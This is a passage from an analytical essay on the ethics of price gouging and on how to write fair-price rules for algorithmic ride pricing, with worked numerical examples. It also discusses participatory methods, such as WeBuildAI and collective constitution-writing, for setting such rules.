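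The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the claim to sales that the seller is free to refuse, that both sides consent to and gain from, and that harm no one else. The Goldsboro men come close to meeting these conditions, because they brought ice that would not otherwise have arrived. But if a Raleigh shop already has a hundred bags in its freezer and would normally have sold them at the usual price, raising the price to $8 harms the people who would have got a bag and now can't afford one. Comparing the sale with no sale therefore does little to defend the hardware shop that raises the price of shovels already in stock.

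Jeremy Snyder replied in *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* that gouging fails to respect people because it undercuts fair access to essential goods. When ice is expensive, someone who only wants cold beer may leave it for others, but a poor diabetic can also go without while a rich household keeps its steaks frozen.

Zwolinski (2009) answered that prices should be compared with the available alternatives, and that Snyder's alternatives are less just. A price cap alone gives the ice to whoever can get to the front of the queue, and rationing needs somebody to run it during a disaster. Snyder (2009), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging*, agreed that efficient supply matters, but only as a means of giving people enough of what they need for a minimally flourishing life.

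Much of their remaining disagreement is about facts. If a high price brings in enough ice for even poor households to get some, Snyder's own aim gives him a reason to allow it. If no more ice can arrive at any price, Zwolinski's case is much weaker. The people Elias and colleagues surveyed seem to have shared Snyder's concern with who gets the goods, since they tolerated high prices more readily when these would eventually improve access.

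### Better off and still wronged

Zwolinski's argument leaves out a second comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if she had met nobody, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price. The dispute is over which comparison matters, so her gain from the sale does not settle whether the seller wronged her.

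A case adapted from the philosopher Joe Horton suggests that an act can be better than doing nothing and still be wrong. A passer-by has no duty to run into a burning house. But if she does run in, finds two children, and could carry out both as easily as one, it would be wrong to leave one behind, even though saving one is better than saving none.

The comparison with the ice is imperfect because the rescuer loses nothing by saving the second child, while a seller who lowers the price loses money. The men needed some profit to make the trip worthwhile. But if $4 a bag would have been enough to bring them, they could not defend the other $4 as the cost of getting ice to Raleigh. Zwolinski concedes that a cap high enough to attract supplies without giving sellers a windfall would be ideal, but he doubts that any merchant or legislator could calculate it. That was a good answer in 1996. A ride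 company with records of how thousands of drivers respond to different fares can estimate such a cap much better than four men with two trucks could, so it has less excuse for not trying to do so.

So it can be wrong to charge a high price to someone who gains from the sale, particularly if the seller is already there, has no competitors and knows that the buyer cannot wait. Others might reply that staying at home is worse than we thought. That would also preserve the nonworseness claim, but it would mean blaming everyone in Goldsboro who had a car and a cool box and stayed at home.

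A wrong of this kind may not justify a ban. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends the view that a deal can be exploitative even though outsiders have good reason not to interfere. Confiscating the ice, for example, did not help the people who wanted it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* makes the stronger claim that many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong, because the buyer's consent is valid.

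Consent is a weaker defence of secret personal prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that interference may be justified when someone knows that a deal is better than nothing but doesn't know that a less exploitative one is available. Most of Instacart's shoppers in Seattle were in that position when they looked up the price of crackers. The encyclopedia also says that a ban on exploitative deals can work when the seller is a monopolist, who may prefer selling at a reasonable price to not selling. FIFA is such a seller, because nobody else can stage a World Cup and it has to fill its stadiums.

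Economics also gives some support to popular opinion about gouging. *Price gouging* (2025) defines the practice by its effects on welfare, without relying on people's sense of fairness. When supply and demand respond little to price, an increase can strain poor buyers and give windfalls to sellers whose gains may count for less in social welfare. The paper's examples are sandbags in a flood and hand sanitiser in a pandemic. Because this argument doesn't depend on popular opinion, it makes the case against gouging on essentials in an emergency stronger than a poll alone could. It offers no comparable support for the dislike of Saturday surcharges.

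### People outside the agreement

The Goldsboro case has only buyers and sellers, but a popular norm can also harm people who had no part in it. Suppose two towns each need 100 sacks of grain to last until the harvest, and one has 120 while the other has 40. If a crowd in the first town stops all the carts from leaving, everyone there eats normally and 20 sacks are left over, while the second town has less than half of what it needs. If the towns shared the grain equally, each would have 80. Even if everyone in the first town sincerely agreed that grain should stay where it grew, their agreement would give people in the second no reason to accept going hungry.

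A free market would not necessarily have shared the grain either, because dealers send it to whoever can pay. If the second town is rich and the first is poor, stopping the carts may be the only way for the first to eat. Showing that the crowd unfairly excluded people who live elsewhere does not vindicate the dealers, because the market excludes people without money.

This case is especially awkward for Walzer because he ties justice to shared meanings, and the two towns may have no common view about whose grain it is. Armstrong, in *Shared understandings, collective autonomy, and global equality*, writes that most readers have taken Walzer to oppose distributive justice between countries, but that Walzer's more recent work is surprisingly sympathetic to it. Reliance cannot settle the case either, since people in both towns were counting on the grain.

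Rawls's method does better because it requires someone who thinks a hungry town may keep its own grain to ask whether she would accept that principle in a year when her own harvest failed. Nissenbaum's presumption in favor of existing norms also allows exceptions, and harm to outsiders is the kind of reason that should defeat a norm.

Modern campaigns also have outsiders, such as the careful shopper who would lose a discount under a ban on personal prices, or the older Australians still waiting for an assessment. They live in the same country as the campaigners, perhaps on the same street, but they stay out of the argument because they do not know they are affected.

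Prejudice can exclude people more deliberately. American lenders once openly refused loans in Black neighbourhoods, and many white homeowners approved. A survey of only those homeowners would have found a clear norm, and a lending system trained on their answers would have applied it. Their agreement did not justify the practice, because the people it harmed had no say and the reasons for it were false or contemptible.

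Honest mistakes are easier to deal with. In seventeenth-century England, according to research that Thompson cites, local authorities could gain credibility in a dearth by prosecuting swearers, drunkards and sabbath-breakers as well as forestallers, because some people believed that God had sent the shortage as a punishment. Punishing swearers fed no one, however many people approved. But a factual mistake does not always discredit the norm behind it, so it helps to ask what people would have wanted if they had known the truth. The crowds that believed the rumours about bones in the flour would have left a miller alone if they had known he was innocent, but they would still have objected to a guilty one.

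### What weight popular judgement deserves

Of the four ideas, Nissenbaum's presumption holds up best against these objections, provided that people test it in the way Rawls described and consider those it leaves out. Under it, whoever breaks a norm only has to explain why, and a good explanation can justify breaking it. A prejudiced or mistaken norm doesn't refute the presumption, because the presumption doesn't depend on norms being right just because people hold them.

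The presumption against secret prices that exploit a buyer's need is fairly strong. People with nothing to gain objected to the landlord, political opponents agree, and sellers rarely defend the practice even when accused of it. The objection also rests on the principle that a seller should not charge more because the buyer has nowhere else to go. A company could still rebut the presumption for a particular scheme by showing, with its own data, that the people in greatest need paid less.

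The initial case against ordinary surge pricing is weaker because the public is divided on it. Castillo's estimate that passengers at all income levels gain from it should count in its favor. But an average gain does not excuse the fares Uber charged people fleeing a gunman.

In disputes over allocation, popular judgement is a better guide to procedure than to outcomes. An institution that refuses to let anyone look at the facts of a person's case should have to explain why. But a hospital can't learn from a protest how to weigh a young doctor's exposure against an older colleague's frailty.

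Sometimes several rules are all fair enough. There are reasons to allocate football tickets by queue and reasons to do it by lottery, and neither method wrongs anybody in particular. If most people prefer the queue, that is a good reason to use one, though their preference would not make an unfair rule fair.

Popular acceptance should count for less than popular objection. People who object to a practice are often harmed by it and can say how, whereas people who accept it may not know about it or may not be the ones harmed. The starving in Bengal did not riot over full shops, but that does not mean they approved of them. If a ride app charged wheelchair users more because they take longer to board, the fact that most passengers were content would not rebut the wheelchair users' complaint.

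## Writing a fair-price rule for an AI system

A shopkeeper can follow the advice not to take advantage of a storm, but a pricing program needs a numerical limit. Dual entitlement, the principle behind most survey answers about price rises, sets the limit at the usual price plus any rise in the seller's cost, which an engineer could write in a single line of code.

### A ride in a storm

In an invented city, a ride usually costs the passenger $20 and costs the driver $14 to provide. The other $6 is the margin, which the driver and the company share. A storm raises the driver's cost to $17. At the usual fare, 150 people now request a ride and 100 cars are available. Each extra dollar removes four requests and adds one car, so at a fare of *p*:

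requests = 150 − 4(*p* − 20)

cars = 100 + (*p* − 20)

Ride requests and available cars match at a fare of $30, when 110 people request a ride and all of them get one. Under dual entitlement, the fare can rise only to $23, which is the usual fare plus the extra $3 of cost. At that fare, 138 people request a ride but only 103 cars are available, so 35 people go without.

| Fare | Requests | Cars | Rides | Unmet requests | Margin per ride |
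|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (usual fare) | 150 | 100 | 100 | 50 | $3 |
| $23 (dual entitlement) | 138 | 103 | 103 | 35 | $6 |
| $30 (market-clearing) | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 | $13 |
| $37.25 (largest total margin) | 81 | 117 | 81 | 0 | $20.25 |

The fairness rule keeps the usual $6 margin but results in seven fewer rides than the market-clearing fare. The size of that loss depends on how drivers respond to fares. If higher fares drew no extra drivers, there would be 100 rides at either $23 or $30, and the rule would change only who got them. Real surges do draw some drivers, so a real rule would probably reduce the number of rides.

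But a program told to maximise the total margin would raise the fare past $30 to $37.25, where (*p* − 17) × (230 − 4*p*) is highest. Only 81 people would ride, and 36 drivers who had come out for the high fares would have no passenger. Competition or the wish to keep customers might hold the fare down. Compared with a monopolist's program, though, the fairness rule would add 22 rides.

A $30 cap would provide the most rides, but it would also more than double the usual margin, which most survey respondents objected to. People who want as many rides as possible therefore need a different rule from people who want nobody to profit from the storm.

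A practical advantage of the dual-entitlement rule is that the program does not have to recognise an emergency. The rule would have kept fares down during the Sydney siege because the siege did little to raise the cost of driving.

### Who gets the 103 cars

At $23 the program still has to choose 103 of the 138 passengers, and dual entitlement has no rule for choosing them. At $30 the fare determines who rides, because 28 of those people drop out.

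With a lottery, each of the 138 has a 75 per cent chance of a ride. That helps someone who can spare only $25 and would have no chance at a $30 fare, but it hurts someone who would have paid $50 to reach a hospital and would be certain of a ride at $30. If demand keeps falling in a straight line as the fare rises, passengers as a group are about $264 better off with the lottery than at $30, counting the difference between what a ride is worth to them and what they pay. The driver and the company together lose $812 of margin.

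A queue could easily waste the passengers' gain. If waiting were as bad as losing $2 for each of the 138 people, the total loss would be $276. *Managing ride-sourcing drivers at transportation terminals* (2025) found that a lottery and dynamic pricing produced almost equal social welfare, but it modeled drivers waiting for passengers at places such as airports. Drivers' waits are much alike, while passengers in a storm can differ greatly in how urgently they need a ride, since one may be going to dialysis and another to a party.

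A mixed rule might deal with the worst cases while only slightly reducing other passengers' chances of getting a car. Suppose ten of the 138 passengers are going to a hospital and the program serves them first. The other 128 then share 93 cars, so their chance falls from 75 to 73 per cent. Some people who live near the hospital would give it as their destination and walk home from there, so the company would need a way to catch them.

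### How a company could beat the rule

The rule depends on two figures that the company itself keeps, the driver's cost and the usual fare. If the company reports a storm cost of $24 instead of $17, the rule allows it to charge $30.

A company may also let its real costs rise. Since 2011, US law has required health insurers to spend at least 80 per cent of individual customers' premiums on medical claims and to refund any shortfall. In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) describe an insurer that collects $100, pays $79 in claims and must refund $1. It gains nothing by keeping claims below $80, so it has little reason to bargain hard with hospitals. Among insurers that had been below the minimum, claims rose by 7 per cent in the individual market, and premiums did not fall. Some of the extra spending may have bought better care.

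A margin fixed in dollars is safer than one fixed as a percentage. The ride company's usual margin is 30 per cent of the fare. A rule that preserved this percentage would allow a fare of $24.29 in the storm and a margin of $7.29, so higher costs would mean more profit on each ride. Under dual entitlement the margin stays at $6, and the company gains nothing by actually wasting money.

But a company does gain if it pays the inflated cost to itself. Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, studied an insurer whose parent company also owns medical practices. The insurer paid those practices 17 per cent more than it paid others, and 61 per cent more where it had at least a quarter of the market, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth strongly disputes the findings, and *Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar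 Prices* found little sign of such higher payments at most hospitals tied to an insurance plan. Still, a ride company with its own insurance firm could raise its premium by $3 a ride and count the increase as a cost.

Outsiders find it hard to tell what Uber's charges pay for. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* describes a line for insurance and operating expenses that took nearly 20 per cent of a ride's cost. A More Perfect Union video by Gardner and Quigley cites an analysis in which the insurance charge rose and fell with the fare rather than the risk. If the rule counted a fifth of every fare as a cost, it would be circular, because raising the fare would raise the "cost" and permit a still higher fare. The storm's $3 would then justify an increase of $3 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or $3.75.

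The company could manipulate the usual fare as well. Before the stormy season it could list the ride at $27 and give nearly everyone a $7 discount. On the night of the storm it could withdraw the discount, add $3 for costs and charge $30. Judging by the survey answers about the car dealer, passengers would mind this less than an open surcharge.

Coles, Australia's second-largest supermarket chain, did something similar with groceries. It sold a packet of throat lozenges for $5.50 for about two years, raised the price to $7 in October 2022, and a month later advertised the lozenges as "Down Down" to $6 (The Daily Aus, *Fed Court finds Coles misled customers with fake discounts*). The Australian consumer regulator sued Coles over the pricing of 245 products. In May 2026 the Federal Court found that 13 of the 14 sample price tickets it examined were misleading (ACCC, *Court finds that Coles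 misled customers over Down Down claims*). Coles had argued that its suppliers' costs had gone up (Lee, 2026, *Federal Court rules Coles misled shoppers with Down Down discounts*), so it justified its prices by both a reference price and costs.

Coles might have won if it had charged the higher prices for longer. K&L Gates' *Discount or Deception* (2026) reports the court's view that the tickets would not have misled anyone if Coles had charged those prices for the previous 12 weeks. The law firm connects that period with Coles's internal policies.

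A better rule would define the usual fare as the median that passengers paid for similar trips over the past year. To raise that median to $27, the company would have to charge many passengers $27 in good weather, and it would lose some of them as customers. The rule should also count only costs that the company pays to outsiders, or have an auditor estimate the rest. The company should publish both the usual fare and its costs. *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation* (2021) found that hiding price differences weakens buyers' concern about fairness and gives sellers more power over prices, so companies have a reason to obscure such figures.

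### What a trained program does with a limit

In *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*, Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a price limit on a simulated fleet of 850 driverless taxis in southern Manhattan. They based demand and normal fares on taxi records from one afternoon and evening in 2013. A program learned by trial and error how to set fares and move empty cars to maximise profit. The researchers then fined it for offering fares above 120 per cent of the normal level.

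With the highest fine, the share of travellers offered such fares fell from 22 to 1 per cent, and the operator's profit fell by only 2.3 per cent. Travellers gained about $6,700 in total, even after accounting for longer waits. But the number who gave up because no car came within six minutes more than doubled, from 309 to 667. Surge fares had mostly taken money from passengers in the afternoon, while cars stood idle, but in the evening they had rationed scarce cars, and some travellers were worse off without the surge fares.

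With the limit, rides rose from 16,157 to 16,609, whereas they fall in the storm example. The fleet size was fixed, and lower fares attracted people from buses and the subway. A price cap may therefore reduce supply less when a company owns driverless cars than when it has to persuade drivers to work.

The rule also faced an easier test in the simulation than it would at a real company, because the normal fares came from old records and the program could not inflate them. Kügler and colleagues tried fining the operator for neglecting some districts. This improved service in the afternoon, but shortages persisted in the evening, when nearly every car was busy. In a version with 1,250 cars, the share of districts below the service target fell from 19 to 9 per cent.

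A fairness limit can make a pricing program's behaviour harder to predict. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026) shows that when the limit is absolute, the fare that brings in the most revenue does not always rise with demand. So an inspector who sees a fare fall as a street gets busier cannot assume the program is broken.

A price limit also makes it slower to learn demand. *Fairness-Aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* covers a seller who has to learn demand while keeping two groups' prices close together. Over *T* rounds of pricing, the revenue the seller loses by not knowing demand in advance grows at least as fast as *T* to the power 4/5. The seller may therefore need 32 times as many rounds to halve its average loss per round. A company may ask to experiment outside the limit first, which would bring back tests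 like Instacart's.

### Equal prices, equal access and equal benefit

The storm rule compares tonight's fare with the usual one. Many people also want a rule that compares one customer with another, and there is more than one way to treat two customers equally.

Suppose the values people place on a ride are spread evenly from $0 to $20 in one district and from $0 to $40 in another. The company charges $10 in the first district. The table shows what it would have to charge in the second to meet each of three standards of equality.

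| Standard | Fare, first district | Fare, second district | Share who ride | Average benefit per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal price | $10 | $10 | 50% and 75% | $2.50 and $11.25 |
| Equal access | $10 | $20 | 50% and 50% | $2.50 and $5.00 |
| Equal benefit | $10 | $25.86 | 50% and 35% | $2.50 and $2.50 |

The benefit is what a ride is worth to a passenger minus the fare, and it is zero for anyone who stays at home. Each standard sounds fair, but the company can meet only one at a time. Equal benefit looks especially doubtful if people in the second district value rides highly because they live far from a hospital, since they would pay the highest fares.

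Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, proved that such conflicts are general. They added a fourth standard, that non-buyers' average valuation of the product should be the same in both groups. All four standards can be met together only if the groups' overall average valuations are equal, and even then they may not be. With demand like that in the example, the only two that can be met together are equal prices and equal average valuations among non-buyers.

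They also studied what happens when a regulator forces a seller's two prices closer together. Narrowing the gap a little increases total welfare, meaning the seller's profit plus the customers' benefit, but narrowing it too far can backfire. In one of their examples, the seller would choose prices of 80 cents and $2.55 without the rule. Once the rule removes more than about a fifth of the gap, the seller earns more by charging everyone $2.55, and the poorer market buys nothing. Even a small step toward equal access or equal benefit lowered total welfare.

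This is a good argument for limiting price differences before banning them. A law could cap the gap in dollars or the ratio between the two prices, and *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes proposals for both. It also cites a field experiment in which better consumer data increased price discrimination and regulation reduced it. But total welfare counts a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar saved by a poor passenger, which is part of what the public disputes. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei also assumed a single seller with enough stock for everybody, so their results do not show what to do when 138 people want 103 cars.

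### Asking people to write the rule

A company can learn from backlash that people hated a $100 fare, but seldom whether its engineers should use a queue or a lottery, so some researchers have asked people directly.

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops to groups such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Twenty-three people (staff, volunteer drivers, donors and workers at recipient organisations) helped design an algorithm, and 15 of them completed every session.

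Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since its last delivery. A program fitted a model to the answers. Participants then wrote their own scoring rules, saw where the rules and the model disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten chose the model and five chose their own rules. One volunteer realised that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count.

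For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had without making delivery less efficient. The people who ate the food took no part because, the researchers explained, they seldom knew how the service worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Food Rescue Hero, the charity's software platform, now suggests recipients partly by how long they have waited, and leaves important decisions to people (Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms*).

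For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on statements about how an AI system should behave. Four of the researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and the team trained a chatbot on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, but objects that the method lets the majority's principles govern everyone. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had tested how closely such a model follows any particular principle. A fare cap is easier to check, because anyone with the records can compare each fare with the limit.

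In 2025, OpenAI surveyed a wider range of countries, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. The company compared their rankings with those of a program applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80 per cent agreement. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), staff reviewed the proposed changes, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others. Staff did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

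In a follow-up, OpenAI asked people to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, which records both whether they favor or oppose a criterion and how strongly. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else rated these, so the ratings cannot show whether an added criterion was a shared norm or a personal wish.

### What deliberation adds, and who decides

All these methods reach people who would never join a protest, and they can present trade-offs that a protest leaves out. Participants could see that a $23 fare leaves 35 people in the rain without a ride, that a $30 fare excludes 28 people who would have requested a ride at $23, and that reserving ten places for hospital passengers lowers everyone else's chance of a ride by two percentage points. The food charity's participants likewise had to weigh sending food to poorer districts against asking volunteers to drive further.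 OpenAI's participants judged each answer separately without weighing one principle against another, which the company acknowledges as a limitation.

Backlash is still the better source on some points. Passengers in Sydney raised a problem that no designer had put in a questionnaire. Protesters also give up their time, while the food charity's participants earned $10 an hour for their opinions. A company could use complaints to find the questions and a panel to work out the numbers. It would need to repeat this, since OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day.

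When groups disagree, the method of counting can decide the outcome. The food charity's algorithm uses the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose three groups rank ways to share out the 103 cars, with two points for a first choice and one for a second. Commuters prefer a queue, then a lottery, then need. Drivers prefer a queue, then need, then a lottery. Hospital patients prefer need, then a lottery, then a queue. The queue wins with four points, against three for need and two for the lottery. If the patients' ranking counts twice because they have more at stake, need wins by five points to four.

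Somebody has to choose those weights. At the food charity the participants chose them, on average giving 46 per cent of the votes to the staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors (*WeBuildAI*). Even the donors thought donors should have little say. That worked among people who trusted the charity and wanted the same thing. Passengers don't have that trust in a ride company or share its goals, and its profit depends on how the rule defines cost and the usual fare.

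A regulator or an elected council should therefore set the definitions and weights, publish them, and explain its reasons to the groups that lose. It can let passengers vote on using a queue or a lottery, but not on whether drivers may refuse wheelchair users.
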